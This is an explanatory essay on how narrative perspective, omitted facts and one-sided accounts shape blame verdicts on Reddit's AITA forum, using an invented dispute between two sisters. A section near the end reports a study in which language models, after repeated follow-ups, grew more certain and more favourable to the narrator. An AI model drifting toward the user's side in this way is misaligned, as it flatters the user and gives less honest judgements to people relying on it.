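The jurors in the story model test a story against the evidence, but readers can also become absorbed in one. Psychologists call this transportation. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) defines it as a state in which a person's attention, emotions and mental images are all concentrated on the events of a narrative. It is related to identification, in which readers take on a character's perspective, but people can experience one without the other.

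Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed the standard questionnaire for measuring absorption in a story. Readers rate how far they agree with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In the first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death at a shopping mall. Highly absorbed readers thought such violence was more common than less absorbed readers did, and they rated Katie more favorably (48 versus 43 on a 60-point scale). Readers were just as absorbed when the researchers presented the story as fiction as when they presented it as news.

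Absorbed readers may have differed from the others in some way that also affected their beliefs. Green and Brock partly addressed this problem in a later experiment in the same paper. They used reading instructions to reduce transportation, and readers' beliefs and ratings of the characters then moved less in the direction of the story. In another experiment, highly absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text, so absorption could help an AITA narrator whose account has weak spots.

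Most of this research measures general attitudes, though, not blame for a particular act. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviors* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined many studies and found that exposure to a story correlated at 0.17 with beliefs that matched it and at 0.19 with matching attitudes. These effects are small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in beliefs. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) analysed 132 effect sizes for transportation itself, and likewise describes its consequences as changes in responses, beliefs, attitudes and intentions. A reader could come away from Nina's post more worried about lending money to relatives without blaming either sister more.

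The closest evidence on blame is a 1999 study by Strange and Leung, which Green and Brock describe. Readers of two different stories disagreed about who was responsible when students dropped out of school, and how much they disagreed depended on how engaged they were. Because the stories differed, the study can't show that absorption changes blame when the facts stay the same. AITA readers may also resist absorption more than people who read for pleasure, because they open a post to find fault with someone.

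## Who tells the story

A post by Nina would be in the first person. It would tell readers what she was thinking but not what Clara was thinking, and it would come from someone who wants strangers to clear her. Nearly every AITA post combines these three features, but they can occur separately and may affect verdicts in different ways.

### Three meanings of perspective

"Who tells the story" can refer to grammatical person, the choice between "I", "you" and "she" for the central character, or to access, meaning whose thoughts and reasons the reader learns. Van Krieken, Hoeken and Sanders (2017), in *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters*, distinguish the two and point out that a story that uses "she" can reveal as much of a character's beliefs and desires as one that uses "I".

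The third meaning is whether the narrator has a stake in the verdict. A narrator can be part of the story without having a stake, as when a bystander describes a quarrel but doesn't care who gets the blame.

Here is how Nina might tell the story of the wedding dinner:

> My sister Clara lent me $2,000 in March, and I promised to pay it back by June. By her wedding in September, I hadn't paid any of it back, and I was too ashamed to bring it up. At the wedding dinner, Clara asked me about the money in front of the other guests at our table. We argued for several minutes, and I went home before the speeches because I didn't want to spoil the rest of her evening. Clara stayed until the dinner ended. We have not spoken since.

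Clara's version could have the same events in the same order:

> I lent my sister Nina $2,000 in March, and she promised to pay it back by June. By my wedding in September, she had paid back nothing, and I had begun to think she never would. At the wedding dinner, I asked her about the money in front of the other guests at our table, without thinking how it would sound. We argued for several minutes, and she went home before the speeches. I stayed until the dinner ended, though I wanted to leave too. We have not spoken since.

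A guest who sat with them might write:

> Clara lent her sister Nina $2,000 in March, and Nina promised to pay it back by June. By Clara's wedding in September, Nina had paid back nothing. At the wedding dinner, Clara asked Nina about the money in front of me and the other guests at our table. They argued for several minutes, and Nina went home before the speeches. Clara stayed until the dinner ended. As far as I know, the sisters have not spoken since.

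The guest also writes as "I", but the account is almost identical to the neutral one because the guest doesn't know either sister's reasons. The guest seems to have little stake in the verdict, although readers might suspect some loyalty to the bride. If Nina replaced "I" with "she" in her own version and kept her reasons, she would still have a stake, but readers might not realize it. Real accounts by the two sisters would probably differ more than these do, because wrongdoers and victims tend to select different facts.

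### Sympathy or suspicion

Actor-observer theory is one reason to expect Nina to benefit from telling the story herself. In 1972, the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people usually explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by their character. Nina would say she left because Clara had embarrassed her, while a guest might say that Nina can't take criticism. If Nina's account puts readers in her position, they should also explain her leaving by the situation, and blame her less.

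The theory has much less support than its place in psychology textbooks suggests. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, describe a meta-analysis of 173 studies in which the average effect was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method. The average effect fell to zero after a correction for unpublished results. The predicted difference appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. This looks more like people making excuses and taking credit than a general difference between actors and observers. The difference could still matter on AITA, where events are mostly negative.

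Malle and his co-authors ran six new studies and again found no evidence for the classic theory. They propose distinguishing between reasons and background causes instead. A reason is something the person had in mind when deciding to act, such as "Clara had humiliated me". A background cause helps explain the act but wasn't part of the decision, as in "Nina has always been thin-skinned". On their account, people tend to give reasons for their own actions, while observers rely more on background causes. The six studies supported this, and the researchers found that the wish to make a good impression partly explains such differences.

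Grammatical person also affects how a narrator can present a reason. Nina can write "I left because Clara had humiliated me", which states her belief as fact. A guest who writes "Nina left because she thought Clara had humiliated her" attributes the belief to Nina without vouching for it. Malle and colleagues point out that including or omitting a phrase like "she thought" can convey the speaker's attitude toward the person described. A researcher who rewrites a post from "I" to "she" therefore has to decide whether to add such phrases, and either choice could influence readers.

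The opposite prediction is that Nina's account will make readers suspicious. They know she wants to be cleared, so her reasons may sound like excuses, while the same reasons in the third person could seem impartial. But people are not always suspicious when they should be. In Flusberg and colleagues' experiment on sexual assault, participants responded no differently when the accused man called himself a victim than when his friend called him one.

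### The same conflict from the other side

Studies of identification offer the best evidence that readers can be drawn to whoever tells the story. A reader who identifies with a character adopts that character's goals, and so feels glad when the character succeeds and sad or angry when they fail.

Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, tested how far this depends on the narrator. In their first study, 120 students, half of them law students, read about a conflict between a murder victim's widow and the lawyer defending the murderer. Some read a version told by the lawyer, and others read one told by the widow. As van Krieken and colleagues report, law students generally identified more with the lawyer, but they identified more with the widow when she told the story. A second study found the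 same pattern among medical students who read about a family doctor in conflict with an elderly patient's son.

The narrator also influenced readers' attitudes, apparently through identification, except among participants who felt very similar to the professional's opponent. In *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion*, de Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012) likewise told a story from the perspective of one of two opposed characters. In both experiments, with 120 and 200 participants, the perspective changed readers' attitudes through identification. Van Krieken and colleagues describe another study, in which students read a story from the point of view of a character who wanted higher tuition fees. The students identified even with this character more than with one who opposed higher fees.

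It is harder to establish that identification caused the change in attitudes. Researchers usually measure identification with a questionnaire after people have finished reading, and van Krieken and colleagues doubt that this captures the experience well. Readers who came to agree with the widow might also report having identified with her. The experiments also measured attitudes rather than verdicts, and switching to the widow's version changed the "I", the thoughts and the narrator's stake all at once. The studies are therefore useful for predicting what might happen if Clara posted instead of Nina, but they provide little evidence about why it would happen.

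Readers also identify more with characters they like, and they like characters whose actions they approve of. An AITA reader who disapproves of Nina by the second sentence may never see the dinner from her side, even if she includes many of her thoughts.

Taking someone's side may also change what a reader considers important. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, asked people to judge harmful acts either from their own perspective or from other people's. Blame depended more on the outcome when participants judged from their own perspective, and more on the wrongdoer's intention when they judged from other people's. So readers who imagine themselves in Nina's place might think less about why Clara asked the question and more about how humiliating it was. This is speculative, because imagining a wrong done to oneself isn't the same as reading somebody else's account of one.

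### Changing only the pronoun

Grammatical person alone seems to have a small effect. A meta-analysis by Chen and Bell, cited in *The Effect of Narrative Voice on Subjective Construal* (Niese, 2025), combined 16 experiments on health promotion. Compared with third-person stories, first-person stories increased both identification with the main character and readers' sense of being at risk from the health threat by a tenth of a standard deviation. The advantage of the first person was greater when the story was in the past tense and when the main character resembled the reader. Most AITA posts are in the past tense, and many readers will have had family arguments like the ones described.

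Some individual studies find less than this. *First-Person Versus Third-Person* (2023) compared the two in explainer videos about stress at work, with 364 participants, and found no effect on identification. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, readers of first-person stories were somewhat more likely to report seeing events through the character's eyes, but that is much weaker than excusing what the character did.

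Niese's own five experiments suggest that grammatical person may change how people understand a text. Participants preferred more abstract descriptions of a person's actions after reading about them in the third person, and more concrete ones after reading about them in the first. Neither version was more persuasive overall, but first-person testimonials worked better with concrete arguments and third-person testimonials with abstract ones. An abstract reading could make either sister look worse, since "went home before the speeches" might become "abandoned her sister", and "asked about the money" might become "shamed a guest".

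*Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) provides some evidence that the first person can arouse suspicion. It reports that people often rate someone as more moral after learning that she has been wronged, even though she has done nothing different. In one story, a student called Sarah has classmates over to study, and one of them later breaks in and steals her iPad. In another, a manager takes credit for an employee's slogan. Some participants read these stories in the third person, while others read the same information as the victim's own words to a friend.

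In the third person, both victims gained moral standing. In the first person, the employee did but Sarah didn't. Jordan and Kouchaki suggest this may be because Sarah wasn't there when the theft happened, which gave participants more reason to doubt her account. The explanation is plausible but tentative, and they had only two stories to compare. A significant effect in one version and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't prove that the two versions differ. If they are right, people would have less reason to doubt Clara when she describes what Nina said at the table than when she explains why Nina went home.

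The first person can have a stronger effect when it puts the reader in the position of the person acting. In one experiment from *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, participants judged a person who saved others by sacrificing either himself or someone else. They rated self-sacrifice more favorably (4.44 versus 3.47), but only when the pictures and text showed the scene in the first person. That perspective seems to have made the choice feel like the participant's own. Nina's "I" refers to a stranger on the internet, so readers can easily follow her story without imagining themselves in her place.

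### Camera angles

Video is useful for comparison because researchers can film one event from several positions at once. The words and actions stay the same, so any difference in judgement must come from the camera position.

*Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2001) reviews research on police interrogations. In the first study, three cameras recorded a staged interrogation in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting and she eventually confesses. Each of the 24 participants watched one recording and rated on a nine-point scale how much the detective had coerced her. The average was 3.13 when the camera faced the suspect, 4.75 when it showed both people equally and 6.75 when it faced the detective. Participants were about equally confident in all three groups, so they don't seem to have felt they were missing anything.

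The study was tiny, but the researchers later tested the effect with other crimes and longer recordings. They attribute it to salience, the tendency to give too much causal weight to whoever is easiest to see. When the suspect fills the screen, the confession seems to come from her, so it looks more voluntary. Police in many countries normally point the camera at the suspect. Lassiter and colleagues report that their findings influenced New Zealand's national policy on recording interrogations.

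Police body cameras are closer to a first-person story because they film what the officer faces and show little of the officer. Dashboard cameras show the officer from outside. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019), 250 participants watched real incidents, including two shootings, from one type of camera or the other. Those who saw body-camera footage thought the officers had acted less intentionally. They also blamed the officers less, by 0.63 standard deviations, and recommended less punishment, by 0.76. Jones, Crozier and Strange later found a similar effect on judgements of intent (*Look there! The effect of perspective, attention, and instructions*).

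Seeing the event through the officer's eyes doesn't seem to be why viewers excuse him. When Turner and colleagues asked some participants to take his perspective, it made no difference to their ratings of intent or to the gap between the cameras. The ratings depended on whether the wearer's body was visible. In a later experiment, people wearing body cameras did obviously intentional things, such as kicking over a trash can. Ratings of their intent averaged 4.97 when their bodies were out of view and 6.46, about the same as for the dashboard camera, when their arms or feet appeared. Showing the wearer's name and photograph didn't have this effect.

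This weakens the comparison with first-person stories. Nina appears in her post every time she writes "I", while the wearer of a body camera may not be visible in the footage. A closer equivalent in writing might be "an argument started", which doesn't mention who started it.

Turner and colleagues' last experiment also compared video with a written account. They gave 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then accelerated and crashed. Among those who read only the report, 75.9% would have indicted the officer for battery, compared with 69.1% of those who also saw dashboard footage and 52.8% of those who also saw body-camera footage. Yet the people who read only the report gave the lowest ratings of the officer's intent, so their judgments of intent can't explain why they were the most willing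 to indict. The researchers suspect that these participants imagined something different from what the videos showed.

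## What the story leaves out

The two sisters' accounts of the wedding dinner gave different reasons, but both mentioned the loan, the broken promise and the guests at the table. A real narrator can drop any of these. Nina could post this:

> At my sister Clara's wedding dinner in September, she asked me about money in front of the other guests at our table. We argued for several minutes, and I went home before the speeches because I didn't want to spoil the rest of her evening. Clara stayed until the dinner ended. We have not spoken since.

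Every sentence is true, yet many readers would misunderstand what happened at dinner. They have to guess why Clara brought up money, and might suppose she wanted Nina to help pay for the wedding. Nina has also changed "the money" to "money", because "the" could lead readers to suspect a debt.

Readers guess wrong because of what they expect from an honest speaker. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners assume a speaker will tell them what is relevant and as much as they need to know. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that people therefore take whatever a moral scenario mentions to be important. It is just as natural to assume that anything important would have been mentioned. If Nina doesn't mention an unpaid loan, readers may conclude that there wasn't one.

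When a story misleads by omission, readers form the false belief themselves, so they have no false sentence to challenge as they would with a lie. Omission is also harder to undo than slanted wording or a misleading order, because a careful reader can put events back in sequence but can't recover a missing fact by rereading.

### What victims and wrongdoers leave out

Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, collected people's stories about being angered and about angering someone else. Wrongdoers generally described what they had done as understandable, while victims tended to describe it as arbitrary or senseless. Victims also placed the incident in a longer history and wrote about harm that continued afterwards, but wrongdoers tended to treat it as a single event that was now over.

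The researchers suggest that this difference may help cause conflicts. A victim might hold back her anger several times and then react to all the provocations at once. The wrongdoer, who noticed only the last one, sees an overreaction. This could explain the "sudden turn" that Harvey noticed on AITA, where the other person starts to shriek for no apparent reason. The narrator may have left out the earlier provocations because he never realized they were provocations.

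But those stories were about different events. People may simply have remembered senseless injuries when they wrote as victims and understandable mistakes when they wrote as wrongdoers. *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (Stillwell and Baumeister, 1997) avoided this problem by giving all participants the same story. They read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. The researchers could then compare each retelling with the original to see what was missing.

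Perpetrators and victims both distorted the story to about the same extent, and significantly more than a control group did, mainly by omitting inconvenient facts. Perpetrators left out facts that made the offence look serious or themselves look responsible, and embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts. Victims concentrated on how serious the offence was and played down the perpetrator's good deeds. This happened in all three of the paper's studies, including one in which the researchers asked some participants to be as accurate as possible. These participants had only imagined being part of the story and had no reputation to protect, so Nina has more reason to be selective than they did.

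A milder version of the same bias appears in *I and My Friends are Good People*, a study of everyday rudeness. Each participant imagined either committing a rude act or being the target of one. Those who imagined committing it rated the behaviour more favourably, by 0.39 standard deviations, and thought its cause was more temporary.

Readers can't tell from an account's length whether it is selective. For *Being hurt and hurting others* (2005), Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin asked 112 children, from preschool to tenth grade, to tell one story about being hurt by another child and one about hurting another child. The two kinds of story differed in content and coherence but were equally long and detailed.

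A narrator may also come to believe her own selective account. In *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, participants read a story, wrote a slanted letter about one of its characters and later tried to remember the original. The slant of the letter affected how much they remembered and in which direction they erred. Nina has probably told several friends about the dinner before she posts. If she left out the loan each time, it may no longer seem to her like part of what happened that evening.

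### How readers judge one side

AITA readers know they are hearing from one party, so they could allow for what the other might say. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people do this when the missing side is obvious.

In the first experiment, 137 students read neutral summaries of six legal disputes. In one, David Thornton, a union representative, sued a drugstore for false arrest. The manager had called the police when Thornton insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. One group read both sides' arguments in every case and voted for a side. The others read one side's arguments, or none, and predicted how many of 20 fully informed students had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded them that those 20 students had seen more information. For comparison, the fully informed group also made predictions.

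The third experiment used two of the cases and 203 new students. This time, actors playing the lawyers argued each side on video for nearly four minutes.

| Arguments the students had seen | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

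In both experiments, students who had heard only one side leaned towards it and were slightly more confident than students who had heard both. The researchers measured confidence by asking for a range that had a 90% chance of including the true number of votes. In the first experiment, the range averaged 10.4 votes after one side and 11.1 after both. The more confident students were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and his co-authors think confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together. One side's case contains no contradictions, so it feels more certain. The story model of jury decisions includes a similar test of coherence.

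The bias seems to come from failing to think about the other side at all, rather than from believing that it has a poor case. Before making a prediction, half of the 149 students in the fourth experiment had to rate the strength of the arguments they hadn't seen. On average, they expected those arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Yet giving the rating cut the gap between the predictions of the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

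These students had an easier task than AITA readers. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the neutral summary, so anyone could have worked out roughly what the other side would say. Readers of Nina's shortened post can't work out that there was a loan. The bias was largest when the two sides had equally persuasive arguments, and small when the fully informed students nearly all agreed. AITA is meant for people who are unsure whether they were in the wrong, so its cases may often be closely balanced ones, where hearing only one side matters most. But the students were predicting other people's votes, and they might have been more careful with their own verdicts.

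Readers who don't know that anything is missing have even less reason to withhold judgment. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. The full article had three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other versions each had the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

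Among participants who read the full article, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against. Participants who read only one side rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide as highly as those who read everything did. They were also more confident, at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for those who read everything. The researchers call this the illusion of information adequacy.

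The name may be slightly too strong. The adequacy questionnaire asked whether there was enough information, but also whether it was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and half an article can be as believable as a whole one. Participants in every group also said they still had some questions. The confidence result doesn't depend on the questionnaire, though, and it matches what Brenner and his co-authors found.

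Some participants then read a second article with the arguments they had missed. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the groups' overall recommendations became indistinguishable from the fully informed group's. These participants' average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Gehlbach and his co-authors had expected first impressions to be harder to reverse, and they suspect that people changed their minds easily because they had no prior opinion about a fictional school. AITA readers have no prior opinion about Nina either, but if readers learn about the loan only on the second day, the forum has already attached its label.

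### How much silence should count

Readers who know that narrators omit things still have to decide how much to allow for it. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose Nina posts her fuller account, which includes the loan but doesn't say whether Clara had asked for the money before the wedding. If Nina had ignored several private messages from Clara about it over the summer, asking at dinner would look much more reasonable.

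Before reading the post, a voter puts the odds that Nina is at fault at 1:1. The facts in the post are four times as likely if she is not at fault, so the odds of fault become 1:4, or a probability of 20%. The voter also believes that there were ignored messages in 75% of cases where a narrator like Nina is at fault, and in 12.5% of cases where she isn't. Narrators leave such messages out 80% of the time, whether or not they are at fault. Apart from their connection to fault, the messages are unrelated to the facts in the post.

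To update the odds, the voter multiplies them by the probability of what she sees if Nina is at fault, divided by its probability if Nina isn't.

| How the voter reasons | Probability if at fault | Probability if not at fault | New odds of fault | Probability of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nina mentions no messages, so there were none" | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.875 = 0.07 | 7% |
| "There were none, or Nina left them out" | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85 | 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.975 | 0.25 × 0.85 / 0.975 = 0.22 | 18% |
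| "There were ignored messages" | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.125 = 1.5 | 60% |

The first voter is far too sure of Nina's innocence. The second has reasoned correctly, but her 18% averages two situations she can't tell apart. In about 79% of posts like this one, there were no messages, and the narrator has a 7% chance of being at fault. In the other 21%, the narrator has hidden the messages and has a 60% chance of being at fault.

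Both voters would probably still choose NTA. Allowing for omission makes the second voter less confident, but only the missing fact would change her vote. Greater suspicion wouldn't help much either. If every narrator hid such messages, the voter could learn nothing from silence, and the probability would return to 20%. It could go above 20% only if narrators at fault hid them more often than blameless ones. Even if narrators at fault always hid them and blameless ones hid them half the time, it would be just 21%.

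A suspicious voter has better reason to look again at what Nina did say. Psychologists have found that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less, which they call the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains it as a reasonable inference about the speaker. Someone trying to persuade would use the best argument available, so a weak one suggests there was nothing better. If Nina's only defense is that she left early to be considerate, a voter might conclude that the facts she told favor her by less than 4:1.

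### Asking for the missing fact

Readers who think a fact is missing can vote INFO and ask for it. INFO rarely wins, and it makes up only 2% of the labels in the bot's statistics.

People probably ask for facts more often than this suggests. If the narrator answers quickly, readers can vote for something else, and some of the many comments without a verdict may also be questions. But the answers still come from the narrator, which limits how well questions can make up for what the story leaves out.

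The most useful questions are those whose possible answers lead to different verdicts. In the example, asking whether Clara had sent messages could raise the probability of fault from 18% to 60% or, if the voter trusts the answer, lower it to 7%, whereas asking what the guests ate could not change it.

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method for training a language model to ask a question about a described action, such as "lie to my friend". During training, a second model generates two possible answers, one that strengthens the usual judgement of the action and one that weakens it. The researchers add each answer to the description and run both versions through Delphi, an early model that judges short descriptions of actions as bad, okay or good. The more Delphi's two judgements differ, the larger the reward for the question, so the system learns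 to ask questions whose answers affect the judgement more.

Delphi gives a probability for each of its three judgements, so the researchers compared two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set is from the average of the two. It is zero if both answers to a question lead to the same probabilities. For the question about Clara's messages, with answers that lead to 60% and 7%, it would be about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

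The researchers collected starting examples for the system by showing each of 6,425 situations to five people and asking what they would want to know before giving advice. Two or more people wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. When someone tips "decently", for instance, one person might ask about the service and another might ask whether the tipper can afford it.

The researchers then tested the system on 500 situations. For 44% of its questions, human raters could think of one answer that would support their first judgement and another that would reverse it. The figure was 34% for a version trained without the reward. Just asking "why" did fairly well, at 37%, which suggests that people often most need to know the motive.

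A rival method wrote a range of questions for each situation and kept the one whose answers led Delphi to the most different judgements. It reversed Delphi's judgement more often than the trained system did (33% of answers, compared with 25%), but raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. So a question that changes a model's verdict would not always change a person's.

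Delphi judged phrases, while an AITA post has hundreds of words and includes its own account of the motives. The system's questions were also mostly about the person who acted. Fewer were about how the other person saw things, which is the information Nina's readers lack about Clara.

Kilov and colleagues later tested whether general-purpose language models notice missing facts by themselves. They gave moral scenarios to six models and to members of the public, then had about 590 people compare the answers in pairs. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, four of the models did better than people at identifying what else would be worth knowing. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, only Gemini 1.5 Flash was notably better than people at identifying missing information, and three models were worse than people at picking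 out the relevant facts.

Those models are now old, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that papers reporting poor moral reasoning by models have overstated their evidence. A model may also recognize that a fact is missing and still judge without it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models remain undecided in moral dilemmas, in one version by choosing "I need more information", but they almost never did.

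Withholding judgement whenever a fact is missing would be no better, because some missing facts couldn't change the verdict. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested this with medical decisions. Models often reached a conclusion when a missing fact could have changed it, but they also failed to reach one when no missing fact mattered. To avoid both errors, a model has to consider every possible value of the missing fact, including unlikely ones, and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

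A user who keeps asking about the same incident may also get a more confident answer without supplying any new facts. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 604 accounts of ambiguous social encounters, written by two language models, and asked eight other models to explain the other person's behaviour. They followed up three times, the last time asking for a clearer answer. By then, the models were more certain and their interpretations were more favourable to the narrator. When they asked for a clearer answer straight away, without the earlier questions, the answers were less certain and less favourable to the narrator than after the full sequence, so a fair response to that request may explain only some of the change.

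## Evidence from forum posts and the limits of voting

Most of the experiments so far used stories that researchers had written. AITA has hundreds of thousands of real stories with verdicts, so researchers can check whether posts that draw blame are worded differently from posts that don't.

### Wording and verdicts in real posts

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the laboratory findings on agentive wording also hold on the forum. They collected 22,795 posts from November 2018 to April 2019 that ended in YTA or NTA, with about 685,000 judgements in total. They used software to label the agent and patient of each verb and identify passive sentences, then counted how often the narrator filled each role.

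They expected blamed narrators to use the passive about themselves more often, because in earlier experiments victims seemed more responsible when they were the subject of a sentence like "X was threatened by Y". Instead, the narrator was the subject of 45.8% of the passives in NTA posts, but only 37.4% in YTA posts. This is less surprising given that a narrator who writes "I was removed from the bridal party" is reporting something another person did to her.

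The results for agents and patients matched the researchers' predictions, but the differences were tiny. Narrators made up 50.2% of the agents in YTA posts and 48.2% in NTA posts, a gap of less than one verb in a typical post. They made up 23.2% of the patients in YTA posts and 23.8% in NTA posts. The software counted grammatical agents, so a narrator who wrote "I don't want" was counted as an agent even though she had done nothing.

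Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict verdicts from these features. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when every prediction is correct. Always guessing NTA scored 0.37. A model that used only the length of each post scored 0.55. Adding agents and patients raised this to 0.56, so these grammatical roles improved very little on length alone. A model that used 43,110 words and word pairs reached 0.62.

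Xi and Singh's study of AITA, *The blame game*, used 32,696 posts from July 2020 to July 2021 and many more features, including emotion words and hedges. An odds ratio above 1 means that the narrator's odds of being blamed rise with the feature. The ratio was 1.93 for narrators as agents (doing things), 0.53 for narrators as patients (having things done to them) and 0.66 for hedging. Describing the other party with words of disgust went with higher odds of blame for the narrator (2.16), so insulting the other party may backfire.

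The figure of 1.93 may be compatible with Zhou and colleagues' gap of two percentage points, even though it looks much larger. An odds ratio describes a one-unit increase, and since this feature is a ratio, one unit is probably far more than the difference between two ordinary posts. Some of the other coefficients are hard to interpret, since both a more positive sentiment score (1.78) and an overall negative tone (3.18) went with more blame. Together, the study's features scored an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for random guesses and 0.72 for BERT, an early language model.

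Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Author as Character and Narrator*, separated what narrators do in their stories from how they tell them. They treated age, gender and control over events as features of the character, and pronouns, emotion words and concrete language as features of the narrator. Using 38,060 posts of at least 500 words, they correlated each feature separately with the verdict instead of building one model to predict it.

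No feature had an effect larger than 0.27 standard deviations. NTA posts had more concrete language, more mentions of family and more uses of "I". YTA posts had more words such as "think" and "feel", which Giorgi and colleagues take as a sign that the narrator is offering opinions where readers want facts.

Giorgi and colleagues found that narrators who came across as active and in control were more likely to be cleared, which contradicts the other two studies. *The blame game* scored agency with a similar list of verbs and found that it doubled the odds of blame. The results might conflict because the studies used posts of different lengths, or because *The blame game* considered all its features together. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that blamed narrators may be presenting themselves as victims. If so, they might be writing passively because they expect to be blamed and want to avoid it.

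### Why these are only correlations

People who behaved badly have different events to describe, so they may write differently even if wording has no effect on readers. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 narrators behaved badly, and that voters always recognize this and ignore the wording. Half of the 400 write mostly about their own actions, because they started the trouble, while only a third of the other 600 do.

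Voters then blame the narrator in 200 of the 400 posts in the active style (50%) and in 200 of the other 600 (33%). The odds ratio is 2, slightly higher than the one in *The blame game*, even though no voter paid attention to style. Xi and Singh warn that their coefficients don't show direct causal effects.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. If guilty narrators know that soft wording reduces blame and use it more than innocent ones, softly worded posts could still receive more blame on average. Zhou and colleagues raise the related possibility that narrators who feel guilty describe events differently, and that commenters respond to this self-blame rather than to what happened.

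In some cases the verdict may cause the wording. The word most strongly associated with YTA in Giorgi and colleagues' data was "edit". Narrators use it to mark additions to a post, which they often make because commenters are already criticizing them.

Much of a correlation between a poster's gender and the verdict can come from the events themselves. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger trained a model to read a comment and decide whether it blamed or cleared the person who had posted. The model agreed with the verdict acronyms in AITA commenters' replies 89% of the time. They applied it to the top comments under 666,097 posts on two other forums, r/relationships and r/relationship_advice, where people give their age and gender. Men's odds of a negative judgement were 46% higher than women's on the first forum and about 35% higher on the second. The odds rose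 by less than 1% with each year of age. The model may be less accurate on these forums, where commenters give advice and don't have to state a verdict.

The gap is larger on AITA, where men's odds of being blamed were 2.21 times women's, according to *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2025). Voters could be biased against men, or men could be posting about worse conduct. To separate these explanations, the researchers used language models to pair posts by men and women that described similar situations. Across 699 pairs, men were blamed 6 percentage points more often.

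Human raters then checked 100 of the pairs. Among the pairs they judged similar, the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant, compared with 30 points among the rest. Most of the original correlation therefore seems to come from what men and women post about. The paper's title overstates the result, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the similar pairs runs from −10 to 16 points. The researchers also found some bias against men in posts about friendship and relationships.

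Matching posts works less well for studying the effect of wording. Researchers can pair a man's post with a woman's and compare the verdicts each received, but they know what happened only from the posts. Two narrators may have done different things and described them in the same way.

Random assignment would solve this problem by keeping the conduct the same, as it does in the laboratory. Betti and colleagues describe the ideal test of gender's effect, in which people judge the same post with the narrator's gender chosen at random, and note that they can't run it on Reddit. Giorgi and colleagues propose a similar test of wording, in which researchers change which person a post's verbs portray as having power and online workers judge the new version.

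Such a study would need about 390 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in blame from 55% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need many posts, since the Croatian experiments found that grammar affected blame in some stories and not in others. Readers should vote before they see anyone else's verdict.

### More votes, same slant

A popular AITA post gets far more than 390 readers, but a larger crowd doesn't necessarily correct for a slanted story. Large crowds cancel out errors that differ from one person to the next. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

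Suppose each voter would blame Nina with probability 0.55 if they knew all the facts, but her slanted post lowers this to 0.45. Everyone votes independently, and the majority decides.

| Number of voters | Chance that the majority blames Nina, full facts | Chance that the majority blames Nina, slanted post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

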